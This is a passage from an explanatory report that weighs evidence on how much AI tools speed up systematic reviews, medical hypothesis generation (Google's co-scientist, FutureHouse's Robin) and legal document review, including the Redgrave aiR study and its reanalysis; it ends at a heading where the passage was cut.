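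The researchers scored screening against the final decisions of each review's original authors. The human pairs' 81.7% therefore measures how well they agreed with another group of people, and some of the shortfall may be honest disagreement about what is eligible. For extraction, the researchers built a better answer key by having people settle disputed values without knowing where each value came from.

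Cao and colleagues ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal, with 146,276 citations between them. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao's abstract for a May 2026 conference, reports that reproducing and updating the reviews took two days and equates this with about 12 work-years of traditional reviewing. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original authors had found 64. Some of the extra 50 may be newer than the original searches, since the run also updated the reviews. However, in the first version of their paper, Cao and colleagues attributed a median of two studies per review to likely omissions by the original authors.

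With the extra studies included, effects became statistically significant in two of the 12 reviews and stopped being significant in another. That is a lot of change for documents that doctors treat as settled, but it may not change the advice to patients, because an estimate can cross the significance threshold after moving only slightly. The more complete set of studies may be more valuable than the time saved.

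### What the two days leave out

Cao and colleagues have since revised the preprint and narrowed its claims. In 2025 they called otto-SR an "end-to-end" workflow that ran "from initial search to analysis" with "superhuman performance". The abstract of the revised *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a workflow for screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. The risk-of-bias assessment is new, and they tested it on 345 studies. Agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 and 0.95 on two standard rating tools and 0.74 on a third, where 1 is perfect agreement.

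The revised abstract omits the figures of two days and 12 work-years, although Cao's conference abstract still includes both. The revision also makes clear that two people checked the screening and extraction output used in the new meta-analyses. The conference abstract appeared in a supplement to the journal *Value in Health*, but the full study was still a preprint in June 2026.

Justin Clark, who works on review automation at Bond University, made a similar criticism soon after the first version came out. He told Nature that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (excerpted in Price 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). At that time, otto-SR did not design the review, search for studies, rate their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. For the 12 Cochrane reviews, other people had already chosen the questions, written the protocols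 and worked out how to search. The two-day figure also excludes the time for the human checking and any peer review.

The figure of 12 work-years may also overstate the work saved. It implies a full work-year per review, which is more than the 164 person-days of the average environmental review and several times the hours that Rose and colleagues recorded for typical reviews in Norway. It also seems to cover whole reviews, while otto-SR replaced only some of the steps. If screening takes 30% of the work and extraction 20%, as in the figures above, removing both would halve the work per review, not counting time spent on checking. Doubling the output of review teams would be a large gain, but much smaller than doing 12 work-years of reviews in two days.

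The comparison is fairer for updates to existing reviews, because the question, protocol and search strategy carry over and most of the remaining work is the part that otto-SR does. Cao told Nature that the system had updated one review in 20 minutes. Clark expected software to be able to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought that a system able to produce a review from scratch would take longer to develop.

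### Screening a given set and finding the set

otto-SR's 96.7% is the share of eligible studies it kept from a list that somebody gave it. A study missing from the list can't be kept, so the recall of the whole process is the recall of the search multiplied by the recall of the screening. If the search finds 80% of the eligible studies and the screener keeps 96.7% of those, the review ends up with 77%.

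Language models that do the search themselves have often missed many relevant articles. In a test of six models against a human review that contained 18 articles, the best model found 13. One reason, Margaret Foster told The New Republic, is that AI tools don't have access to all the databases, so they give a "false sense that everything has been searched". Foster directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library. Many of the best databases require expensive subscriptions, which a better model would still need.

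In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well AI systems find studies and how well they select them. They collected 422 published meta-analyses and a shared pool of 140,585 articles from PubMed, a free database of medical papers, and tested the systems on 86 of the meta-analyses. Their best search tool, trained on the other meta-analyses, ranked the pool for each question. On average, its top 200 articles contained 91.7% of the studies that the human reviewers had included, so about 17 of the 200 were relevant.

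Three language models then each received the 200 abstracts with the eligibility criteria and wrote a report listing the included studies. The best model listed 51.2% of the correct studies. Better search hardly helped, because when Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct articles, its reports still listed 48.0% of them, and eight of the 86 reports listed none.

The models in *MetaSyn* did a different job from otto-SR, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The *MetaSyn* models wrote a whole report in one go and listed 10 to 13 articles on average, while the complete lists averaged nearly 20. They may have listed only what seemed the most important studies. Xie and colleagues also built a system that screened titles and abstracts as a separate step, but it did no better, keeping 49.0% of the relevant articles it had found. That system screened only titles and abstracts,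 whereas otto-SR also read full texts. Careful prompts also help. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model screening new papers for a continually updated review kept every study that the reviewers finally included and cut the screening work by about 80%. How well a model screens therefore depends heavily on the setup, and a good result with one setup is weak evidence about another.

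The 91.7% probably overstates how well the search works. Xie and colleagues built the pool partly by looking up the titles of the included studies, so it is far smaller than PubMed and has a higher share of relevant papers. They matched only about two-thirds of the titles listed in the test reviews to PubMed records, and the score leaves out the rest. The search also did badly on questions whose key condition rarely appears in a title or abstract. For a review of how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, the tool's top 100 contained fewer than 30% of the right articles.

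### Reviews timed with and without AI

The UK government commissioned one of the few comparisons that timed a whole review. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in Britain. They had similar experience and got the same briefing, search terms and inclusion rules. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI search tools, Elicit and Consensus. This was a rapid review of an economic question, not a full systematic review, but the steps are much the same.

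| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | 1.8 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | 0.7 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | 1.3 |

Up to the first draft, the researcher with AI was about 1.6 times as fast as the one without. The government departments that had asked for the review thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and the extra revisions reduced the overall speed-up to 1.3 times. The researcher with AI was also slower at selecting papers, apparently because the other researcher had already got to know them while scanning.

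Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, but the two reference lists, of about 20 each, had only four references in common. If either list were treated as the correct one, the other would have a recall of about 20%. Both lists looked credible, so a rapid review on a broad topic probably has many acceptable sets of sources, and recall may not be the right test. With one researcher on each side, the difference in hours could reflect the people more than the tools. The tools also date from early 2024.

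Trials of single review steps report similar time savings when a person decides the final answer. In the randomised trial in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people extracted data about 23% faster with a language model. The difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster on a task of about half an hour. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two medical researchers were 26.9% faster with AI suggestions, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

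The savings look much larger when the model works alone. According to *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model took 3.5 hours to extract data that took people 25 to 30 hours, making it seven to nine times faster. Having a person check each value therefore removes most of the possible saving.

Screening papers without people can lower recall. *AI Time and Motion* timed three ways of screening 234 publications. AI alone took 81% less time than manual screening but found only 48% of the relevant papers. AI and people together took 51% less time and found 81%, while manual screening found 89%. Better models have probably narrowed this gap, and otto-SR's results suggest they can exceed human recall. But a team that wants to rely on AI screening has to show that it works for its own question, which takes time.

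Most published figures cover only one step of a review. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* (2025) reports a median time saving of 60%, based on only eight data points, with most of the benefit during screening.

Rose and colleagues tested whether savings of this kind carry over to complete reviews. They compared 39 reviews from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, where staff had earlier reported saving 60% to 90% of screening time with machine-learning tools. Reviews that used the tools as recommended took 27.6 weeks on average, and reviews without them took 28.2 weeks. The reviews with the tools required more working time, 667 hours against 291.

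The tools may still have saved time. After statistical adjustment, the data are consistent with anything from nearly halving the time a review took to lengthening it by more than half. The comparison was not randomized, and Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews done without the tools were simpler or more urgent. The tools also predated generative AI and mostly ranked or sorted papers. Still, a saving of 60% or more on one labor-intensive step did not visibly change how soon reviews were ready.

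One reason, Rose and colleagues noticed, is that some reviewers used software to put the papers most likely to be relevant first, reached the point where no more relevant ones were turning up, and then screened thousands of remaining papers by hand. Rose and colleagues analysed these reviews separately, so this practice doesn't explain the main result, but it does show how easily a team can add a fast tool without dropping any of its old routine.

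### Cochrane's evaluations in 2026

Cochrane has been cautious about AI. In November 2025 it published a joint statement with three other organisations that set standards for reviews. The statement, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), holds review authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. In practice, they still need to spend hours checking. The June 2026 survey *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* gives some support to Cochrane's caution. It found that studies of these models rarely included safeguards that others could verify.

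Rupa Sarkar, who became Cochrane's editor in chief in March 2026, is more negative about the time savings. She writes in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that Cochrane has been testing tools for screening and extraction, and that for each review the whole process has so far taken longer than doing the work by hand. Both the tool and its operator need long training before the results are reliable. She doesn't report the hours. The training should take less time once a team has used a tool on several reviews, so her statement is better evidence about adopting the tools than about using them routinely.

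Sarkar would rather use AI to build shared databases. Today, a team reviewing malaria treatments for children and a team reviewing them for adults each screen papers and extract data. If AI collected all the malaria studies once and people verified the result, both teams could skip those steps. She expects this to save days of manual work on an average review, which is a small share of a year.

Better evidence should come from a trial that compares AI tools with human-only work inside real reviews. Under its protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, the trial covers title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, and measures accuracy and the time people spend on each task. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that it will include about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and start with two commercial tools,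 Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The researchers can drop a tool that does badly and add a newer one partway through, which should keep the results from being out of date when they are published. Cochrane planned to have results in late 2026.

Gartlehner, who leads the trial, says it has to work around two gaps. Reviewers have not agreed on how accurate a tool must be, and nobody has measured how often a tool's mistakes change a review's conclusions. The second gap matters more for saving time. If missing a few small studies almost never changes the conclusions, teams could safely skip much of the checking that now takes up the time the tools save.

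### From faster reviews to guidelines and trials

There is no good evidence yet that faster reviews have led to faster guidelines or trials. None of these evaluations followed a review through to a guideline or trial. The New Republic reported that, as of early 2026, reviews made with the new generative tools had not appeared in the most prestigious journals, where they would be most likely to influence medical practice.

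Speed matters in some cases. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they came out, so doctors and officials had to rely on older evidence. According to a figure that Rose and colleagues cite, about a quarter of all reviews are outdated within two years. Quick updates would help, and updating reviews is what current tools do best.

A faster review doesn't speed up the steps that follow it. A guideline panel still has to weigh benefits against harms and agree on a recommendation. In Norway, the bodies that commission reviews take two to eight weeks to consider a finished one before its publication. A trial still has to recruit patients and wait for their outcomes. If a one-year review comes before a five-year trial, an instant review shortens the cycle from six years to five, a speed-up of 1.2 times. It saves much more time if it shows that earlier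 trials, combined, already answer the question. The two effects that became significant when otto-SR added studies could be such cases, but someone would have to check whether anyone was planning a trial to test them.

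## Medicine: hypotheses assembled from published papers

Literature-based discovery connects papers that address different questions, unlike a systematic review, which combines papers on the same question. Suppose one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C. If nobody has read both sets, the hypothesis that A could affect C may be new, and a person or program can form it by connecting them, without running an experiment. Someone still has to test the hypothesis, which in medicine can take years.

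### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, published the best-known example in 1986, on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow so sharply that little blood gets through. As *EpiphaNet* describes it, Swanson searched for papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had more viscous blood and stiffer red blood cells than normal. He then searched the literature on these blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. Some of those papers showed that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a third link. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, tend to clump in Raynaud's patients, and an ingredient of fish oil reduces the clumping.

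Here A is fish oil, B is the set of changes in the blood, and C is Raynaud's. Both halves of the argument had been published, but in fields whose researchers didn't read each other's work. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, and he found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

Doctors at Albany Medical College reported a trial of fish oil in Raynaud's patients in April 1988, about two years after the argument appeared. Swanson took the result as support for his method. The full article, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, followed in February 1989. The doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil, and tried to provoke attacks at the start and again after six and 12 weeks. In primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, 5 of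 the 11 patients on fish oil who had an attack at the start no longer had one at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil (*p* = 0.05). Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

That result is promising but comes from very few people, and the evidence doesn't seem to have become much stronger since. PeaceHealth's patient guide, *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, gives fish oil two stars out of three, its grade for contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence.

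Two years from hypothesis to trial result would be quick, but Swanson's paper may not have prompted the trial. The doctors said they were interested in omega-3 fatty acids because these, "among other effects", help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so they may well have reached the idea through their own field. The trial suggests that Swanson's reasoning was sound, but not that his paper made the test happen sooner.

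Picking out the one link worth testing is also hard. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes using software to list everything connected to Raynaud's through shared terms. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of association. For migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th on the same measures. A laboratory working down the Raynaud's list by number of shared connections would have tested about a thousand other ideas before fish oil.

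The software had a harder task than Swanson, though. It was doing open discovery, which starts from one topic and looks for a second, unknown topic related to it. Closed discovery starts from two topics and looks for what connects them. Accounts differ on which Swanson did, but according to the ranking study it wasn't open discovery. If so, he already had fish oil in mind when he looked for the links, and a faster search would not have given him that idea.

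### Google's AI co-scientist

Newer systems use language models to choose among the candidates. In early 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini models. It offers first ideas within 15 minutes, and the agents then criticise, rank and improve them over hours or days, according to New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* The agents can also search papers and databases and run AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

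José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain small genetic elements, called cf-PICIs, spread from one bacterial species to another. The team had found the answer but not yet published it. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head full of DNA and a tail that attaches to a particular kind of bacterium. The cf-PICIs build their own heads but no tails, yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species. O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that they take tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

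The co-scientist took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched this answer. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the co-scientist could not have found the result online, because the group had held it back during a patent application. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer.

The group chose a problem whose answer it had already validated, so that it could test the system quickly. Levey writes in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the group realised the system's answers to a new question might take years to validate. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) say in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that validation can take decades.

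The main objection is that the system drew on the group's own earlier work. New Scientist points out that it received their 2023 paper, which already reported that these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The co-scientist may have reached the answer by not applying the same-cell restriction, which had held the researchers back.

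Penadés agrees that "everything was already published, but in different bits". He replies that, of the AI systems his team tried, only the co-scientist put the bits together. Some of the others failed even when the team gave them the paper describing the answer.

This is a fair reply to the charge that the system only looked something up, but it makes the case weaker evidence about literature search. The most important paper was part of the input, so the system didn't have to find it. If some models could not produce the answer even when given the right paper, their problem was not retrieval. The co-scientist also generated competing explanations, criticised them and ranked them, so the result can't be credited to search alone.

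The time saved is also much less than the group's ten years of work. The system could hardly have answered the question before the 2023 paper existed, and the group had its own answer before Google announced the system. Even if the co-scientist had been available the day that paper came out, it could have brought the idea forward by about two years at most. The group would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it.

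Both the biological finding and the AI test appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2025. Gottweis and colleagues report that some of the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. *Nature* published a fuller account of the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in May 2026. It describes drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, that worked in laboratory tests. Google DeepMind (2026) has since opened the system to individual researchers. This partly addresses a complaint from Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who told Horizons that other scientists would need Google's help to repeat such a resource-intensive study.

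A test on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) gave a more mixed result. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the proposed drugs were all well-established treatments for scarring and that there was "nothing new here". However, two of the three drugs the co-scientist selected showed promise in organoids, small pieces of tissue grown in the laboratory. Gary Peltz of Stanford selected two other drugs, which had more published evidence behind them, and neither showed promise. With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If it wasn't, the system helped by judging the evidence better, since a search for the best-supported drugs would have favoured Peltz's choices.

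### Robin and dry macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that covers more of the research cycle. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, with a laboratory test for each. Its first choice concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that engulfs worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make this layer engulf more. It then reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 existing drugs to try.

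A language model ranked the 30 candidate drugs by comparing them in pairs. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten were also in human experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give. The experts' comparisons had helped shape the model's instructions, so some agreement was to be expected. The agreement also doesn't show that either ranking predicts which drugs work.

FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five in a human cell line, and Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme rho kinase, increased engulfing. This first hit was close to plain retrieval. Ghareeb and colleagues looked for the source of the idea and found a single paper in Robin's search that had already shown the effect in cells from human donors. Robin added the proposal to use the compound against dry macular degeneration, which Ghareeb and colleagues believe nobody had made before.

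The second hit depended on more than literature search. Robin analysed the laboratory data, suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and used the first round's results to propose more drugs. The scientists tested ten of them, and the best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. A tool that only searched the literature would not have had the first round's data.

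Ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis. The reason for the gap is unclear, because Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar apart from a background correction that made little difference. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so it is hard to say that ripasudil is better.

The preprint's abstract calls ripasudil "a novel treatment", which is too strong for an effect on cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against this kind of mistake, treating a hypothesis that a laboratory can act on as a broader discovery. FutureHouse was more careful in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, saying the drug needs further validation. It also maintained that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its agents,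 though others called the idea obvious in retrospect. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both Robin's and the co-scientist's hypotheses as largely straightforward proposals that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

### The time left after the hypothesis

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the whole project took 2.5 months, from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the paper, including building the system and running the experiments. Robin's own running time was probably a small part of that. Better software would not change the minimum length of the laboratory work. Before each drug test, the cells had to cover the bottom of the dish and then grow for another seven days, and the test itself took about four hours.

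| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About March 2025 | FutureHouse begins work on Robin |
| May 2025 | Preprint reports ripasudil's effect in a cell line |
| May 2026 | *Nature* publishes the work, which now includes tests in primary human cells |
| Still to come | Preclinical tests and clinical trials |

Rodriques and colleagues' May 2026 update describes a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has used it in humans yet. Treatments like these would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026).

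Robin's searches for ripasudil and both rounds of drug tests all took place in the first 2.5 months, which is only 17% of the 14.5 months to publication in *Nature*. Removing those 2.5 months would make the cycle up to publication 1.2 times as fast. If the remaining tests and trials take another five years, which is only an assumption, the speed-up for the whole cycle falls to 1.03 times.

Given those figures, a still faster hypothesis stage could add little. Nobody knows how much time Robin has already saved, because that depends on when people would have thought of ripasudil without it. Ghareeb and colleagues argue that such ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. By 2010, researchers understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts, but it took them about ten more years to discover, by screening many drugs in the laboratory, that it protects hearing. Ghareeb and colleagues count 22 years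 between the first insights about ketamine and its new use as a treatment for depression.

If a system had connected the evidence at the start, patients might have had these treatments years earlier. But these examples are successes picked with hindsight, and they leave out the plausible links that would have failed in the laboratory. The delays also came before the research cycle began, because nobody had yet chosen the question, so even a saving of ten years would not appear in any project's cycle speed-up.

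## Law: finding relevant documents for a lawsuit

In a large lawsuit, lawyers may have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands. Researchers have been measuring how well they do this since the 1980s. In June 2026, a law firm reported that a language model had cut the lawyers' time for one such search from 1,123 hours to 18, a task speed-up of about 62 times. Nobody has shown that lawsuits end sooner as a result, and official figures on how long they last suggest the effect would be small.

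During the discovery stage of a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute, and the other side must search its files and hand them over. A company that receives a demand gathers the emails and files of the employees involved and removes duplicates. Lawyers then read the rest and decide whether each document is relevant ("responsive", in legal terms) and whether the company may withhold it, for example because it contains confidential legal advice.

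Most of the money goes on this reading. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, collected cost data from 57 cases at eight very large companies, which were not a representative sample. Review typically accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing documents, processing the files for 19% and collecting them for 8%. RAND thought reviewers were unlikely to read much faster. The highest rate anyone claimed was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. Even a trained speed reader would get through only about a page and a half in that time, and would take in about half of it.

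### From keywords to software that learns

Keyword search reduces the reading but can miss most of the relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's 1985 study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, two lawyers and two paralegals searched about 350,000 pages from a real lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and believed they were getting most of them, but across 51 requests the searches found an average of 20%. People had written about the same thing in too many different ways for anyone to guess all the right search terms. For the same reason, keyword searches later missed the 1984 solution to Erdős problem 515.

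In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those examples, instead of guessed keywords, to classify the rest. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued in a law journal that this could be both more effective and more efficient than having people read everything. Their evidence came from a 2009 evaluation on 569,034 emails, in which typically fewer than one email in 100 was relevant to a request. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the results ranged from 87% recall with 67% precision to 69% recall with 88% precision.

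Lawyers were slow to take it up. At the end of 2011, RAND could find no publicised case of anyone using this kind of software, although one study had suggested it would save about 80% of lawyers' review hours. Courts removed one obstacle in 2012, when Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, by Peck himself (2026), calls this the first judicial opinion to do so. A later ruling from the same district, quoted in Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, called it "black letter law" that courts will permit the method if the party producing the documents wants it.

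### Continuous active learning

In the older form of technology-assisted review, lawyers trained the software on samples until its classifications settled down, and then applied it to the whole collection. Continuous active learning has no separate training stage:

1. Lawyers read a few documents and mark each one as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns from these decisions and scores every unread document by how likely it is to be relevant.
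3. The lawyers read the documents with the highest scores and mark those too.
4. The software retrains on all the decisions so far and scores the remaining documents again. It can do this after every decision or after progressively larger batches.
5. The lawyers stop when the highest-scoring documents contain few relevant ones.

Suppose 60 of the first 100 documents are relevant, but after a few weeks only 2 in every 100 are. A lawyer who reads 50 documents an hour now finds only one relevant document an hour. Whether to continue depends on what is at stake in the case.

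With this method, a person still reads every document that goes to the other side, so the work grows with the number of relevant documents. In 2016, Cormack and Grossman published a variant that avoids this, called scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL). The lawyers mark only a sample, and the software classifies everything else. It also estimates the recall and precision at each cutoff, so the lawyers can decide how many irrelevant documents they will accept in order to miss fewer relevant ones.

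A generative tool doesn't need marked examples. Lawyers describe in ordinary language what counts as relevant, test the description on some documents and revise it. The model then labels the whole collection. Much of that description may already exist. *Beyond the Bar*, a study of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, compares the prompt to the protocol that senior lawyers write for human reviewers. Such a protocol can be dozens of pages long.

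### The Redgrave study

Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared the two approaches on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. The generative tool, aiR for Review, and the active-learning software both came from Relativity. The test of relevance was hard because a document had to show that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. A document that only mentioned opioids or sales did not count.

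One lawyer spent 18 hours on the aiR workflow. In the other workflow, 24 people spent 1,123 hours over seven business days reading documents in the order that the active-learning software ranked them. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and marked 73 as relevant. Keeling's *Results Are In* gives the main results, and Cormack and Grossman add the 95% confidence intervals.

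| Measure | aiR | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' and reviewers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |
| Recall | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |

Elusion is the share of rejected documents that were relevant. aiR found 64 of the 73 relevant documents in the sample, and the team found 47. aiR also flagged about 160 irrelevant documents, while the team flagged about 73. The difference in recall is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but it comes from 17 documents and one expert's opinion of them.

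Keeling and his colleagues showed the expert aiR's reasons for 151 documents that aiR had marked relevant and he had not, and he changed his mind about ten of the documents. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, calculates that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or about 12%, on his first reading. Nobody showed him arguments that the documents he had marked relevant were irrelevant, so we can't tell from the study whether aiR corrected him or merely persuaded him.

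Cameron also points to a finding that got less publicity than the 18 hours. The human team estimated, using a standard quality check, that it had found 100% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was 64%. When a reviewer wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, the software learned from the wrong label, and the check could not detect the error. Forty-one years after Blair and Maron, a review team with much better software still greatly overestimated its recall.

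Several of the parties had something to gain from the result. Relativity sells aiR and distributes the study on a page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it promises to show how the tool can cut review hours by 98%. It also published Keeling's own summary on its blog. Cimplifi, another company in the business, provided the human review and hosted the data. In *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), Cimplifi describes its role as neutral and says its reviewers did not know they were part of a study. This makes the human side of the comparison more realistic, because people who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

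### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who wrote a reanalysis later in 2026. They have an interest too, since they developed the older methods they defend. Their main objection is that the 88% and 64% figures come from different tasks. In the team's workflow, a document counted as found only if the software ranked it high enough and a reviewer then marked it relevant, while in the aiR workflow the tool only had to label it relevant. They therefore compared the two systems on each task separately.

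| Who decides | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer must agree with the software | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software decides alone | 88% | 97.2% |

The active-learning software does better on both tasks, but the second row makes it look better than it is, because it had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for reading. Handing over all of them would give a precision of only about 9%, and Cormack and Grossman accept that using the software this way would probably cost too much to be reasonable. The first row mostly reflects the decisions of the reviewers, who had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert thought relevant. Software can't raise recall if reviewers reject the relevant documents it finds.

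The result for S-CAL is more convincing. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the team's decisions and none of the expert's, and it roughly matched aiR on recall and precision. The team had read 31 to 40 documents an hour, depending on whether the 1,123 hours include a later batch of 10,595 documents. At that pace, marking 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours. So a method from 2016 could have saved about 95% of the hours that aiR saved, assuming it needed little other work from the lawyers. The language model reduced the remaining 50 to 65 hours to 18.

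Both estimates leave out the time lawyers may spend reading the flagged documents afterwards. If the sample is typical, aiR flagged about 10,000 documents in the whole collection, some 7,000 of them irrelevant. Reading all 10,000 at the team's pace, to remove the irrelevant ones or look for confidential legal advice, would take lawyers another 250 to 330 hours. The task speed-up would then fall from 62 times to between three and four times.

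However, the advantage of both methods grows with the size of the collection. Writing a prompt or marking 2,000 documents takes the same time for a million documents as for 45,000. A full human review of ten times as many documents, with the same share of relevant ones, could take ten times as long, which would raise the speed-up, before any further reading, to a factor of over 600. The factor of 62 therefore depends on both how many documents Redgrave chose to include and how good the tool is.

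Cormack and Grossman also point out that the test covered only one case, one human team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has not published. The press has covered the opioid lawsuits heavily, which may have helped the model. Relativity would not tell them what running aiR costs beyond the subscription. Results from the same tool can also vary widely. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports an earlier test on 1,600 documents from another matter, in which recall was almost the same, at 89%, but precision was 85% instead of 29%.

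### How much reviewers disagree

The recall figures in both analyses depend on one expert's view of what is relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, the number of documents both mark relevant divided by the number at least one marks relevant. The overlap between the expert and the first-pass team was 0.32, meaning that both marked about 48 of the 149 documents in the sample that at least one of them marked relevant.

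This is normal for the field. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, his agreement with himself ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the question. RAND describes a test in which seven teams of lawyers, with similar training and the same instructions, reviewed 12,000 groups of documents. The share that each team marked as relevant ranged from 23% to 54%.

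The overlap between two readings also gives the recall to expect when one is measured against the other. If both mark the same number of documents and their overlap is *J*, that recall is 2*J*/(1 + *J*). An overlap of 0.6 gives a recall of 75%, and 0.8 gives 89%, so even the archivist might score well below 100% against his own earlier reading. A score of 64% may reflect a different but defensible idea of relevance. aiR reached its 88% differently, by marking about three times as many documents as the expert did, and its overlap with him was only 0.28.

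RAND attributes most of the disagreement to people misapplying the criteria, while Cormack and Grossman think two reviewers can reasonably disagree. The expert's ten changed decisions fit either explanation. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents that aiR labeled responsive or highly responsive, its overlap with the expert rose to 0.42, compared with 0.36 for S-CAL and 0.32 for the human team. The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so the difference could be due to chance.

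### Schulte v. LinkedIn

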